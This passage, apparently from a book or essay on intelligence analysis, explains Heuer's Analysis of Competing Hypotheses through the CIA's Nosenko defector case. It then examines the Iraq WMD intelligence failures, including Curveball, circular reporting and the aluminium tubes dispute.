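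The hundreds of anomalies that had seemed impossible to explain innocently were not independent pieces of evidence. One bad transcript or one drunken evening can produce many discrepancies, just as one informant can produce many reports. The senior officer at the Geneva meetings spoke mediocre Russian and took faulty notes, which his Russian-speaking colleague generally followed when dictating "transcripts" from poor recordings. Nosenko had described one KGB recruit as a repairman of code machines, which became "mechanic" in English, and readers assumed that the man repaired cars. When Nosenko corrected this in 1964, the interrogators accused him of changing his story. Hart told the House Select Committee on Assassinations that Nosenko had also stopped at bars on his way to each meeting to check that nobody was following him, had drunk four or five whiskies by the time he arrived, and had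 then gone on drinking.

Some discrepancies shared a different cause. Nosenko was a spoiled and mediocre officer who did not want the CIA to know it. He misstated the date he joined the KGB to hide that he had failed an examination in Marxism-Leninism and graduated a year late. His parents' friends had got him the job and later saved it. He could not describe the normal procedure for hiring KGB staff because he had never gone through it.

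In what Heuer calls the litmus test, an analyst checks a doubtful source against something the analyst takes to be true. The officers who suspected Nosenko assumed that the KGB had an agent in the CIA and was protecting him with a large programme of deception, a theory that critics called the "monster plot". If a new source claimed to know about Soviet intelligence but reported neither the agent nor the programme, the theory's supporters concluded that he was part of the plot. About a dozen sources came under suspicion. The test would have been sensible if the theory had been correct, but the theory was wrong, and its supporters were rejecting the people who could have told them so. Much of the theory came from Golitsyn. According to Hart, a psychiatrist and a clinical psychologist had separately diagnosed him as paranoid.

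Solie used what Heuer calls cost accounting, which means judging whether the adversary would willingly have given away what the source provided. Nosenko gave leads to some 238 Americans in whom the KGB had taken an interest, and he described where the KGB had hidden microphones in the American embassy. Workmen tore out walls and found 52 of them, most still in use (Heuer says 47, Hart 42). Solie thought it inconceivable that the KGB would have sacrificed so much, and concluded that Nosenko was genuine. Heuer agrees, but points out that this method can only provide evidence against deception. A large sacrifice makes deception less likely, but a source who provides little may simply know little. The method also depends on knowing how much the adversary would sacrifice, and it is most likely to fail in the rare case where the stakes are high enough to justify almost any loss.

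The last approach is the predictive test, in which the analyst predicts what should happen if the deception hypothesis is true, then waits to see whether it does. Nobody in the Nosenko case used it explicitly. Heuer thinks that if someone had, the monster plot would have looked much weaker. Its supporters expected Nosenko to confess, and he did not. They expected to find a KGB agent in the CIA, but a long search found none. They also expected Nosenko's leads to point only to spies who had become useless to Moscow. Some did, but a significant number led to valuable agents. Because the supporters had not written these expectations down as predictions, they could explain each failure away.

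Heuer observes that people tended to choose the test that suited their work. Counterintelligence officers, who spent their careers on odd coincidences, looked at the anomalies. Officers who judged the quality of incoming reports looked at what Nosenko had produced. The Soviet Bloc Division's written criteria for bona fides did not include the value of a source's information, and Solie thought some anomalies might never be explained. Bagley's side did consider the microphones, but classed them as information Moscow could give away, because Golitsyn had already said that the embassy was bugged. People who believed in the plot took more valuable information from Moscow as a sign that a bigger deception was coming, while Solie took it as further proof that there was no deception.

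Secrecy made the dispute worse. Many officers who resented the theory did not know about the reports of a traitor that had inspired it. The division also kept those reports out of its formal assessments of Nosenko, because it thought it should be able to prove its case from his own statements. His defenders accepted the same restriction, so for years they did not answer the argument that had persuaded many of their opponents.

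Heuer had been one of those opponents. He believed in the plot from 1965, and in 1987 he still thought it would have been irresponsible not to consider it seriously. He thought the mistake was holding on to it as evidence accumulated against it. He suggested that the division could have assigned one officer to assume that Nosenko was innocent and see how much of the evidence could be reconciled with that.

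### From a lecture to a procedure

Heuer moved from operations to analysis at the CIA in 1975, partly because he feared that his position on Nosenko had ended his chances of promotion. There he worked on methods of political analysis and read psychological research on how people make judgments. According to James Bruce, a former CIA analyst, in the CIA's *Richards J. Heuer Jr. (1927–2018)* (2018), the agency set up a course on deception after a conference in 1984, and Heuer, who had retired by then, returned to help teach it. He filled a two-hour gap in the timetable with a lecture on Nosenko. Bruce recalls that Heuer had come to see Bagley's report as a prosecutor's brief and Solie's as a defence lawyer's reply, each with evidence selected to support its case. Heuer wanted a method that would make a single analyst weigh both cases fairly.

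Bruce wrote largely from memory, and his account conflicts with Heuer's on one point. Bruce says that Heuer at first found the Thousand Pager persuasive. Heuer wrote that the arguments about motive had convinced him and that he never gave much weight to the Thousand Pager, because he had learned from experience to distrust conclusions drawn from anomalies. Heuer's version is earlier and concerns his own beliefs, so it is probably more reliable.

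The method had origins besides the Nosenko case. In *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, Heuer (1999) collected and revised articles he had written for the CIA between 1978 and 1986. Chapter 4 contains much of the case for trying to refute hypotheses, and it has the same title as an article he published in 1981, before the course existed. The full procedure appears in Chapter 8, *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*.

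### The eight steps, with Nosenko as the example

Heuer wanted to change how most analysts work. They pick the answer that seems most likely, check whether the evidence fits it, and stop if it does. Comparing all the possible answers is harder, because few people can keep five hypotheses in mind and check each new fact against every one. In ACH, analysts therefore write the comparison down.

Step 1 is to list the hypotheses, preferably with colleagues who see the problem differently, because people are poor at thinking of all the possibilities alone. Heuer advises grouping the hypotheses if there are more than seven. He also advises dropping only those that are disproved, meaning there is positive evidence against them, and keeping those that are unproven, meaning there is no evidence for them yet. For Nosenko, three hypotheses are enough: he was genuine and honest about himself, he was a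 plant, or he was genuine but lied about himself. Much of the CIA's trouble came from neglecting the third. When Nosenko admitted to a lie, his interrogators took it as further proof that the KGB had sent him.

In step 2 the analyst lists the evidence and arguments for and against each hypothesis. The list should include the analyst's own assumptions, since these often determine the conclusion, and evidence that is missing. To find the gaps, the analyst supposes that each hypothesis in turn is true and asks what evidence there should be. An army about to attack, for instance, has to make preparations, and their absence may be more informative than any report.

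In Step 3, the analyst draws a matrix with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side, then marks each item as consistent (C) or inconsistent (I) with each hypothesis. Heuer allows analysts to use probabilities instead, estimating how likely they would be to see each item if the hypothesis were true. The matrix below gives both marks and probabilities for six items from Heuer's account of Nosenko. These values are illustrative and do not come from any CIA study.

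| Evidence | Genuine and honest about himself | Plant | Genuine but lying about himself |
|---|---|---|---|
| He announced his defection in a flat, rehearsed manner | C (50%) | C (50%) | C (50%) |
| He became erratic and contradicted himself under hostile questioning | C (60%) | C (60%) | C (60%) |
| He admitted lying about his rank | I (5%) | C (40%) | C (60%) |
| He did not know of embassy operations that he should have known about and that the CIA had already discovered | I (10%) | I (20%) | C (60%) |
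| He appeared two months after Kennedy's death, claiming to have handled Oswald's file and clearing the KGB | I (5%) | C (30%) | I (10%) |
| He told the CIA where to find microphones that the KGB was still using | C (50%) | I (5%) | C (50%) |

The analyst first reads across the rows, comparing the marks for each item to see how diagnostic it is. One of the CIA officers in Geneva thought Nosenko's flat delivery showed that he had been coached. But a real defector might also prepare his words, or suppress his feelings to avoid a scene. A genuine defector whose future was at stake might well break down when his hosts called him a liar, just as a plant might. Neither item helps distinguish between the hypotheses. Heuer found that a great many of the anomalies in Bagley's report were of this kind, and an analyst who looked only at the column for "plant" would have counted them all as support.

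The fourth row records that Nosenko didn't know things his supposed job required him to know. This counts against a plant as well as against an honest officer, even though it makes him look like an impostor. If the KGB had invented the job, it would surely have found out what the CIA already knew and told him about it. His ignorance fits best with a man who exaggerated his own importance.

Step 4 is to refine the matrix. The analyst rewords, merges or splits hypotheses where the evidence suggests it, and adds any unlisted factor that is influencing the judgment. The analyst also deletes evidence that has no diagnostic value, which here means the first two rows. Heuer recommends keeping deleted items on a separate list so that others can see the analyst considered them.

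In step 5 the analyst reads down the columns and judges each hypothesis against all the remaining evidence. The analyst reads across the rows first because starting with a column would mean asking, once again, whether the facts fit a favourite theory. Heuer also tells analysts to concentrate on inconsistencies. A long list of consistent evidence proves little because analysts can easily compile one for almost any reasonable hypothesis, but one clearly inconsistent item may be enough to reject a hypothesis. The hypothesis with the fewest inconsistencies is probably the most likely. The hypothesis that Nosenko was honest has three, the hypothesis that he was a plant has two, and the hypothesis that he was a genuine defector who lied about himself has one.

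Heuer admits that this count gives only a rough ranking, because some evidence matters more and a single mark cannot show how inconsistent an item is. Probabilities can show this. If the three hypotheses start out equally likely and the four items are independent of one another given each hypothesis, multiplying the probabilities in each column and rescaling gives the third hypothesis about 93%, a plant 6% and an honest Nosenko less than 1%. Evidence rarely rules out a hypothesis absolutely, and even the item that fits the plant hypothesis worst has a probability of 5% under it.

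Analysts using the same matrix can reasonably disagree about the starting odds. An officer who knew about Philby, Felfe and Golitsyn's warnings might have thought a plant ten times as likely as either of the other possibilities before hearing anything from Nosenko. After weighing the same four items, that officer would still put the probability of a plant at about 40%. ACH has no column for starting odds, but step 2 requires analysts to list the assumption behind them so that colleagues can challenge it. The Soviet Bloc Division left that assumption out of its formal assessments.

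Step 6 is to find the few items the conclusion depends on and ask what would follow if they were wrong, misleading or open to another reading. Without the microphones, a plant and a genuine defector who lied about himself have one inconsistency each, and the probabilities become 40% and 60%. Nearly all the confidence in the conclusion came from the microphone row. Dropping the Oswald row instead would only raise the probability of the third hypothesis from 93% to about 97%.

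The analyst should therefore check the evidence about the microphones first. Bagley objected that Golitsyn had already given them away. But Golitsyn had said only that the embassy was bugged, while Nosenko identified the offices, where the microphones were hidden in them, and the conversations the KGB had overheard. The State Department would not tear open the walls until it had those details. The row therefore stays in the matrix, although an analyst who thought the KGB already considered its microphones lost would give it less weight.

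Step 7 is to report how likely all the hypotheses are, including the rejected ones, and to explain why. Heuer notes that "probably" can mean anything from 55% to 85%, and that a reader who has to act needs to know what else might be true. Step 8 is to say in advance which future events would change the assessment, which makes them harder to explain away later. Nobody had applied this predictive test to Nosenko. An analyst in 1968 could have written that if Nosenko was a plant, some later KGB defector ought to know about the operation. In the following years, well-placed sources instead reported that his defection had caused real distress in the KGB.

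Heuer insists that the analyst, not the matrix, makes the decision. If the result looks wrong, the analyst has probably left something out and should add it. This is sensible, but it also lets a determined analyst keep adding items until the matrix supports the answer they favour. Heuer claimed that ACH increases the odds of getting the right answer, and others have since tested this claim in experiments. Unlike the two sides in the Nosenko case, people who disagree after using ACH have a common record in which they can find the row on which they differ.

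### Bagley's dissent

Bagley never accepted the CIA's verdict. In *Prepared Testimony of Mr. Tennent H. Bagley* (1978) he told the House committee that Hart had misled it and misused him. In 1981 he sent the CIA's new director a long study arguing that Nosenko was a plant and that accepting him pointed to continuing Soviet penetration of the agency. Jack Fieldhouse examined the study for the director and rejected it point by point. In *Spy Wars*, Bagley (2007) made the case again for the public. He reported that two former KGB officers, Golitsyn and Peter Deriabin, had studied the case in detail and were certain that the KGB had sent Nosenko. Deriabin had also questioned Nosenko in person.

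Others have found Bagley convincing. MuckRock's *CIA abandoned logic to clear Soviet defector Yuri Nosenko* argues that the criteria the CIA used to clear Nosenko now count against him, and that a former KGB chief confirmed Bagley's conclusions. It also quotes the House committee as "certain" that Nosenko had lied about Oswald. That finding counts against the hypothesis that Nosenko was honest, but it does much less to separate the other two, since a plant would have lied about Oswald on instructions, while a boastful defector might have claimed to know a famous file far better than he did and then been unable to keep his story straight. The KGB chief's statement would be stronger evidence with documents, since without them the CIA is again judging a KGB officer by his word.

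Bagley and those who agreed with him could also explain away any single piece of evidence against their case. If Nosenko's information was poor, they could say the KGB was giving nothing away, and if it was good, they could say the KGB was trying to win trust for a larger deception. They treated other sources who supported him as part of the plot. As the secrets reaching the CIA grew more valuable, the most committed believers decided that the Soviet agent being protected must be even more senior, and at one time or another some of them suspected the CIA's own director.

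A perfect deception by definition looks exactly like the truth. Every observation is then as probable under deception as under honesty, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and it can neither refute nor support the hypothesis of perfect deception. Someone who believes that Nosenko was a perfect plant cannot treat his mistakes as evidence against him, because a perfect plant would not have made them. Heuer says of the three joining dates that a man with an invented career could have been expected to memorize such a fact.

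Evidence can make it less likely that Nosenko was a plant, even if it cannot count against the most extreme version of that claim. An analyst might start with a 50% chance that he is genuine, a 45% chance that he is part of a limited operation, in which the KGB would give up only minor secrets, and a 5% chance that he is part of an unlimited one, in which it would give up anything. If he then reveals major secrets, they rule out the limited operation. The unlimited operation explains them as well as a genuine defection does, so the odds between those two remain 5 to 50, and the chance that he is a plant falls from 50% to about 9%. Those who believed he was a plant assumed a larger plot each time the evidence did not fit, but they did not lower their estimate of its probability.

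One former head of the division's counterintelligence group told Heuer that he began to doubt the plot when he learned that a senior East European officer had given the CIA important Warsaw Pact documents for years. He could imagine the KGB sacrificing a few spies to mislead the CIA, but could not believe that Moscow would hand over military secrets on that scale.

A lack of visible signs is still not a safe reason to dismiss deception. A competent deceiver hides the signs, so analysts may be nearly as likely to see none when there is deception as when there isn't. In *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, Heuer applies this to India's nuclear tests of 1998. American intelligence had reported no indication that India would test in the near term. He thinks ACH would have led analysts to consider a further hypothesis, that India was preparing to test and concealing it. They would then have had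 to ask whether they could expect to see preparations at all. According to the CIA's Bruce, a graduate of the deception course used Heuer's approach to show that Libya had fooled American analysts by pretending that an accidental fire had destroyed its chemical weapons plant at Rabta.

The KGB did later run an operation of roughly the kind that Bagley suspected. From at least 1986, according to an article that the CIA reprints as a model for contributors to its journal, the KGB used several channels to persuade the CIA that it had not lost its Soviet agents to a traitor. One story was that brilliant work by KGB counterintelligence, helped by careless American tradecraft, had exposed them. In fact Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, had betrayed them. The KGB was thus willing to protect a spy by offering the CIA another explanation for its losses, as Bagley thought it had done with Nosenko's story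 about Popov's letters. This is weak evidence about Nosenko, since the operation began more than twenty years later and there is still no sign of the traitor he was supposed to protect. H. Bradford Westerfield, who reprinted Heuer's study in a collection of declassified articles, thought that its cogent defence of Nosenko had contributed to a lasting rejection of the old suspicions, and eventually to the CIA's years of reluctance to suspect even Ames.

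## Iraq's weapons programmes, 2002 to 2004

In October 2002 the American intelligence agencies reported in a National Intelligence Estimate, their joint assessment, that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. The United States and Britain invaded Iraq in March 2003. The Iraq Survey Group, which then searched the country for the weapons, concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme and destroyed its chemical weapons stocks in 1991. It found no biological weapons or factories for making them.

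Three official inquiries examined what had gone wrong. The US Senate's intelligence committee reported on 9 July 2004, and a British committee led by Lord Butler, a former head of the civil service, reported five days later. The third was a presidential commission, known as the WMD Commission, led by former senator Charles Robb and judge Laurence Silberman. According to the Arms Control Association, it told President Bush in March 2005 that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgments. The WMD Commission's *Case Study* traces most of the error to two pieces of evidence, the claims of an informant codenamed Curveball and a purchase of aluminium tubes.

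### One informant, almost a hundred reports

Curveball was an Iraqi chemical engineer who had sought asylum in Germany. German intelligence officers questioned him from early 2000 and passed the results to the US Defense Department's human intelligence service, which distributed almost 100 of his reports to other American agencies between January 2000 and September 2001. (The WMD Commission calls the Germans only "a foreign liaison service".) He claimed that Iraq had put germ factories on trailers to hide them from United Nations inspectors, that one had been producing since 1997, and that he had been present when an accident at a production site killed twelve workers in 1998.

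The Germans would not let the Americans question Curveball, saying that he refused to speak to Americans and knew no English. One American did meet him in May 2000, a Defense Department officer on loan to the CIA who wanted to find out whether he had been exposed to a germ agent or vaccinated against one. The results were inconclusive, but the officer noticed that Curveball spoke excellent English and seemed to have a hangover. The CIA did not interview him until March 2004, a year after the invasion.

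Nobody in Washington thought it was their job to find out whether Curveball was telling the truth. The Defense Department's human intelligence service regarded itself as a "conduit" and left that to the analysts who read the reports. The analysts, at the CIA's weapons centre, WINPAC, could check only whether his story was coherent and technically possible, and it was. When the agencies called him "credible" in the National Intelligence Estimate, they apparently meant only that, although most readers would have thought it meant he was reliable.

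The agencies grew more certain without getting much more evidence. In December 2000 they wrote that credible reporting from a single source suggested Iraq had produced biological agents, but that they could not confirm it. By October 2001, WINPAC judged that Iraq "continues to produce" at least three agents. In the estimate a year later, the agencies stated with "high confidence" that Iraq had biological weapons. The Acronym Institute's *Senate Intelligence Committee Report on Pre-War Intelligence on Iraq* (2004), which reproduces the committee's main conclusions, describes one way this can happen, called "layering", in which analysts build a new assessment on an old one and leave out the old one's doubts.

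### What the analysts took for corroboration

The agencies attributed the claim about mobile factories to several sources, but about 97% of the reports came from one of them, Curveball. The other three had each supplied a single report.

One of the three was another asylum seeker, who reported in June 2001 that Iraq had transportable germ factories and withdrew the claim in October 2003. The Iraqi National Congress, an exile group that wanted to overthrow Saddam Hussein, had brought a second of the three to the Defense Department. The CIA and a foreign intelligence service soon judged that he was inventing his information, and the Defense Department issued a notice warning of this in May 2002. But it did not recall his original report or attach the notice to it, so analysts had to remember the notice and recognize which report it referred to. Within two months they were using the report again.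 It went into the estimate and into Secretary of State Colin Powell's February 2003 speech making the case against Iraq to the UN Security Council.

The last source described fermentation equipment on trucks and railway cars. He had got this from someone else, and the foreign intelligence service that handled him refused to tell the Americans who it was, so they could not rule out that he and one of the other sources had the same informant.

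The CIA's investigators found no link between Curveball and the exile group after the war, so these men probably did not copy one another. They may still have shared a motive. The CIA came to think that Curveball lied to get permanent asylum, and an exile who wants asylum or an invasion has a reason to report weapons whether or not they exist. According to the Toledo Blade (2004), the Senate committee found that the CIA believed Iraqis who reported weapons programmes and purposely disbelieved those who denied them. If analysts discard every denial, the remaining reports will agree whether or not the weapons exist.

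Satellite pictures and other intelligence also supported Curveball by confirming that some of the buildings he described were where he said they were. A CIA officer argued in December 2002 that this showed he had been there, but not that he knew of any germ production. An honest witness and a former employee with an invented story would both get the buildings right. American contractors had also reproduced his design and found that it worked. The Federation of American Scientists' *How Did U.S. Assess Iraqi Bioweapon Production?* reports that the bioweapons expert Milton Leitenberg noticed a "cryptic reference" to this work and thought it left questions unanswered. The contractors' success showed only that such a factory was possible, and a chemical engineer could presumably have invented a working design.

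Curveball had described the route by which trailers entered and left a site at Djerf al-Naddaf, but satellite pictures showed a wall across it. This evidence could have shown whether he was lying. Two foreign services pointed out the contradiction in 2001. The analysts set the pictures aside because they did not fit the rest of his story, and speculated that Iraq had put up a temporary wall to deceive anyone viewing the site by satellite.

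After the invasion, Curveball was used to corroborate his own account. Two suspicious trailers were found in Iraq, and in May 2003 the CIA presented them as probable biological weapons plants. When Curveball was shown photographs of them, he identified components like those he had described. The Iraq Survey Group later found that the trailers were almost certainly for making hydrogen.

### Circular reporting between governments

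The same reports also passed between governments. Several allied services received Curveball's information, and at a meeting in 2001 all those present judged the core of it reliable. A policymaker who heard that they agreed might have thought each had its own evidence. The WMD Commission concluded that extensive sharing of reports, and even finished analysis, was one reason Western services seemed unanimous about Iraq. The services often withheld their sources' identities from one another for fear of leaks, so they could not see that they were relying on the same people. *Iraq Intelligence 'Seriously Flawed'* (Cordon, 2004) reports that Britain also had to withdraw claims about recent germ production because the reports behind them were unreliable.

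Repetition was hard to spot inside Washington as well. Analysts usually could not tell whether a series of CIA reports came from several sources or repeatedly from one. The President's Daily Brief, a set of short articles that the president receives each morning, made this worse. If an official asked a question about an article, the answer often became another article, which other readers could mistake for further evidence.

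In another case, three intelligence reports relied on the same set of documents. A foreign service gave the CIA the reports in 2001 and 2002. They described an agreement by Niger to sell Iraq 500 tons of uranium ore concentrate, and one claimed to quote the agreement word for word. The documents themselves reached the American embassy in Rome in October 2002. The State Department's intelligence bureau warned that they might not be authentic, but the CIA did not examine them for months. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, recognized them as forgeries as soon as it received copies. One referred to a meeting on "Wednesday 7 July 2000", but that date was a Friday. The CIA then recalled all three reports because they were based on the forgeries.

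### Doubts that did not reach Powell

Some people at the CIA distrusted Curveball. In the autumn of 2002 the head of the division that dealt with the German intelligence service had lunch with one of its representatives and asked to see Curveball. The representative replied that Curveball was "crazy", had had a nervous breakdown and might be a fabricator, and that the German service would deny all this in public. The division chief passed this on but thought it "no big deal", because he assumed there was plenty of other evidence and could not imagine that Curveball was "it".

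On 19 December one of his officers argued at a meeting that nobody had properly vetted Curveball, whose reports had improved over time and tailed off once the Germans gave him residence. A WINPAC analyst replied that the reports were detailed, technically accurate and supported by another source. The CIA deputy director's assistant, who had called the meeting, regarded the analyst as the expert on the case and played down the doubts in his summary. On 27 January 2003 the CIA's station in Germany warned that nobody had been able to verify Curveball's information, which Powell used nine days later.

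The division chief says he warned the deputy director, John McLaughlin, before the speech and mentioned the problem to the director, George Tenet, by telephone the night before it. McLaughlin does not remember a warning, and Tenet says they did not discuss Curveball. The WMD Commission did not settle the dispute, but it observed that criticism of Curveball became milder when people wrote it down and as it rose through the ranks. Better communication would not have been enough, though, because the WINPAC analysts knew about Curveball's drinking, his erratic behaviour and another foreign service's suspicion that he acted like a fabricator, and they still believed him.

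Investigators in Iraq eventually learned that his employer had dismissed him in 1995, the year he claimed the secret programme began there, and that he had been abroad at the time of the supposed accident. The CIA could hardly have learned this before the invasion, but it already had the pictures of the wall. When its officers finally questioned him about the wall, he could not explain it, and the CIA withdrew all his reports in May 2004.

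### Centrifuges or rockets

The agencies based their nuclear judgment chiefly on Iraq's purchase of aluminium tubes. In early 2001 they learned that Iraq planned to buy 60,000 tubes of a very hard alloy from Hong Kong, according to a later New York Times account based on the Senate committee's report. Until then they had agreed that Iraq had not restarted its nuclear weapons programme. Such tubes could be used as the bodies of small rockets or as rotors in gas centrifuges, which spin uranium gas at high speed to concentrate the isotope needed for bombs. Iraq already had an 81-millimetre rocket, the Nasser 81, copied from the Italian Medusa.

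The CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency argued that the tubes were for centrifuges. The Energy Department, whose laboratories are the government's main authority on nuclear technology, thought they were for rockets, as did the State Department's intelligence bureau and the IAEA. The table arranges the main evidence from the WMD Commission's account in a matrix like Heuer's.

| Evidence | If the tubes were for centrifuges | If the tubes were for rockets |
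|---|---|---|
| The alloy, 7075-T6 | Likely, since rotors have to be strong | Likely, since Iraq and fourteen other countries had used it in rockets |
| Exactly the same dimensions as tubes that Iraq used in its rockets in 1996 | A remarkable coincidence, or a disguise | Almost certain |
| Narrow bore and thick walls | Unlikely, since Iraq's own earlier prototype could enrich four to five times as much uranium | Likely |
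| Very tight manufacturing tolerances | Odd, because the tubes would need modifications that made such precision pointless | Odd, but common when inexperienced engineers copy a design |
| A price of up to $17.50 each | Likely | Likely, since an American firm quoted $19.27 for less exact tubes |
| A tube survived spinning at 60,000 revolutions per minute | Likely | Also likely, since the strength of the alloy does not depend on the buyer's plans |
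| Iraq said the tubes were for rockets | Likely, as a cover story | Likely, as the truth |

The CIA's side relied mostly on the alloy, the tolerances, the price and the spin test, none of which separates the two hypotheses well. They showed that the tubes *could* go into centrifuges, which every agency accepted. The tubes' match with Iraq's old rocket tubes, and the poor performance expected of them as rotors, favoured rockets over centrifuges. If, for illustration, a buyer of rotors had a 5% chance of ordering exactly the dimensions of Iraq's rocket, and a buyer of rocket bodies a 90% chance, an analyst who began by thinking centrifuges four times as likely as rockets should have lowered the probability of centrifuges from 80% to about 18%.

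The CIA's analysts answered the point about performance by arguing that Iraq would build what it could rather than what was best, and that centrifuges with aluminium rotors were the only kind it had made without much foreign help. The tubes also resembled two early designs. The Energy Department replied that one of these had never got beyond a pilot plant, and that the tubes' walls were too thick for the other. It added that Iraq was seeking enough tubes for 100,000 to 150,000 centrifuges, far more than any country trying to build a bomb had ever operated. The CIA's argument makes an inefficient rotor less surprising, but it doesn't explain why the rotor would have the measurements of a rocket.

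A CIA officer suggested obtaining the specifications of the Medusa to see whether they matched the tubes. This would have tested the agency's view, but in early September 2002 the agency turned the suggestion down, saying it did not need the information because the tubes were for centrifuges.

Some analysts went further and counted Iraq's explanation against it. An Army intelligence unit, the National Ground Intelligence Center, called it "a poorly disguised cover story". But Iraq would have said that the tubes were for rockets whether or not that was true, so its statement had a likelihood ratio close to 1. The WMD Commission found that almost nothing could disprove the analysts' theory, because they took both confirming and contradicting facts as support for it. Bagley's colleagues had reasoned about Nosenko in the same way. In both cases, a past deception had made analysts afraid of another.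 Those studying Iraq had discovered in 1991 that it was much closer to a bomb than anyone had thought.

The Iraq Survey Group concluded that the tubes were for rockets. It was puzzling, though, that Iraq kept trying to import better tubes when, shortly before the war, it was accepting lower-quality local ones for the same rocket. The investigators attributed this largely to bureaucracy and to engineers' fear of the official in charge.

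### How the estimate handled dissent

The estimate recorded the disagreement. The Energy Department and the State Department's bureau both dissented about the tubes, and the bureau also dissented from the conclusion that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The CIA told senior officials that the agencies differed and that the Army unit, the "national experts on conventional military systems", found it highly unlikely that the tubes were for rockets.

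That second opinion reassured the CIA, but the unit's two main rocket analysts did not know the dimensions of the Nasser 81, although the Energy Department had published them in August 2001. The agencies that intercept communications and study satellite images also sided with the CIA at the meeting on the estimate. Neither was an authority on rotors or rockets, so their support could add little unless they had some way to tell if the CIA was wrong. One senior official complained that the FBI's vote on an estimate counts as much as the Energy Department's, even when one of them plainly knows more about the subject.

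Counting votes, as the estimate did with the phrase "most agencies", also hid a contradiction. All the agencies except the State Department's bureau agreed that Iraq was rebuilding its programme, but their reasons were incompatible. The CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency said that they would not have reached this conclusion without the tubes. The Energy Department, which knew most about centrifuges, thought the tubes were for something else and relied on the rest of the evidence, such as Iraq's attempts to buy magnets and the reports of uranium from Africa. If the Energy Department was right about the tubes, and the other two agencies were right that the remaining evidence was not enough, then the State Department's bureau was right not to join the majority.

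The Senate committee agreed with the dissenters. According to *Iraq Intelligence Failures* (Kerr, 2004), it found that the information available at the time indicated that the tubes were for rockets, and that some of the CIA's accounts of its tests were misleading or incorrect. Kerr adds that members of the administration played down the dissent when they cited the tubes in public.

### The press

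The public first heard about the tubes on 8 September 2002, a day before a senator asked for the estimate. In a front-page article in the New York Times, Michael Gordon and Judith Miller reported, mainly from unnamed officials, that Iraq was trying to buy tubes that American officials believed were for centrifuges. The same morning Vice President Dick Cheney discussed the tubes on television and referred to the article. The newspaper had got the claim from the administration, so Cheney was not an independent second source, though he would have seemed like one to anyone who had read the article. He would have said much the same if the claim had been false.

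A second official would have satisfied the rule from Watergate but helped little, because officials who had all read the CIA's assessment were no more independent than two FBI agents with the same file. The reporters needed someone who had examined the tubes and could say that the CIA was mistaken, and the Energy Department had such people. The Times did report the dispute five days later, but it put the story on an inside page and emphasized the CIA's view.

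In a note of 26 May 2004, the paper's editors admitted that some of its coverage of Iraq had not been as rigorous as it should have been. Several articles had relied on Iraqi exiles who wanted to overthrow Saddam Hussein, and officials who favoured an invasion had often been eager to confirm what the exiles said. The exiles were also supplying the government with information, so an official who confirmed an exile's story could have been repeating it rather than providing independent evidence. The editors said the article about the tubes had come from intelligence sources, not exiles, but should still have been more cautious. Enkin points out that Miller's source had a strong interest in regime change.

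Jonathan Landay and Warren Strobel, reporters for the regional newspaper chain Knight Ridder, produced a more sceptical account. They spoke more to career officials in the intelligence agencies, the armed forces and the State Department than to political appointees. In September 2002 they reported that the lack of hard evidence worried some officials, and in October Landay described how analysts disagreed about the tubes. Career officials can also share a motive, and some of these opposed the war. But many worked close to the evidence and were free, at least in private, to disagree with the administration, so their answers about the tubes could depend on whether the CIA's case was sound.

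### The charge of political pressure

None of the three inquiries found that the agencies had told the administration what it wanted to hear, though many people suspected it. The Senate committee reported no evidence that officials had tried to make analysts change their judgments, and the WMD Commission reached the same conclusion. Lord Butler's committee found no deliberate distortion, according to The Washington Times (2004), but it criticized the dossier that Tony Blair's government had published in September 2002. According to RFE/RL (2004), the committee said that the dossier's language may have suggested "fuller and firmer intelligence" than existed, and that a claim about weapons ready for use within 45 minutes should not have been in it.

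The American findings rely heavily on the statements of analysts, who all denied having changed a judgment under pressure. Such denials are weak evidence, because an analyst who had given way would be reluctant to admit it, and one who had been influenced without noticing would deny it sincerely. The senators disagreed about what the finding meant. The Los Angeles Times' *Question of Pressure Splits Panel* reports that the Democrats, led by Jay Rockefeller, endorsed the report but objected that it failed to explain how hard it was to judge independently when the most senior members of the administration had already announced their conclusion.

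The Carnegie Endowment's *Intelligence Failures* (2004) argued that the change between earlier assessments and the October estimate "suggests, but does not prove" that policymakers had influenced the agencies. Jessica Mathews, Carnegie's president, was blunter in a statement from the Carnegie Endowment (2004), saying that officials' demands for raw intelligence, and the separate intelligence cell they set up in the Pentagon, were hard to explain any other way.

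The timing is evidence against pressure as the main cause. Curveball's reports led the agencies to raise their estimate of the germ programme in 2000, before Bush took office, and the CIA had decided that the tubes were for centrifuges before the administration began its campaign for war. Analysts said they felt the most pressure over Iraq's links with al-Qaeda, and officials repeatedly told them to look through the old reports again. Yet they did not find the operational relationship the administration suggested, and Rockefeller agreed that they had judged this question correctly. It is hard to see why pressure would have been enough to produce the weapons estimate but not a finding that Iraq and al-Qaeda had such a relationship.

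It may still have made analysts less willing to express doubt. An Energy Department analyst told the WMD Commission that nobody had pressed the department to agree that Iraq had a nuclear programme, but that it "didn't want to come out before the war" and say there wasn't one. WINPAC analysts described managers who rewarded judgments that fitted the consensus. Two who called for reassessments after the invasion said they were made to leave the centre. But analysts working on other subjects had similar complaints. In a survey in April 2004, 17% of WINPAC's analysts said some managers with strong views made it difficult to publish opposing ones, compared with 23% across the CIA's analytical directorate.

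Neither American inquiry had yet examined how politicians used the intelligence. The Senate committee had put that off to a second phase, and the president had not authorized the WMD Commission to investigate it. The inquiries therefore cleared the administration of dictating the estimate, but did not address whether officials had exaggerated it.

### Bad method or too much certainty?

The Senate committee and the WMD Commission mainly blamed bad method for the mistaken assessments. Analysts started with the reasonable hypothesis that Iraq had weapons, came to presume it was true, and then demanded proof that it was false. They explained away evidence that did not fit. In a memorandum, the CIA interpreted UN inspectors' years of unsuccessful searching as a sign that the mobile factories were "well hidden". The WMD Commission remarks that the analysts seem never to have considered that there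 was nothing to find, which in Heuer's terms means leaving a hypothesis out of the matrix.

The political scientist Robert Jervis accepted most of these criticisms but doubted that better methods would have led to the right answer. In *Why Intelligence Fails* (2010) he argued that the agencies' conclusion was the most plausible given their evidence, and that their real fault was being too certain of it. Saddam Hussein had used chemical weapons and hidden his programmes before, and he obstructed inspectors even though this did great harm to his country. Few people could think of a reason for him to do so if he had nothing to hide. Jervis also objected that the inquiries had studied only a failure and no successful estimates, so they could not know whether analysts who turned out to be right had reasoned any differently.

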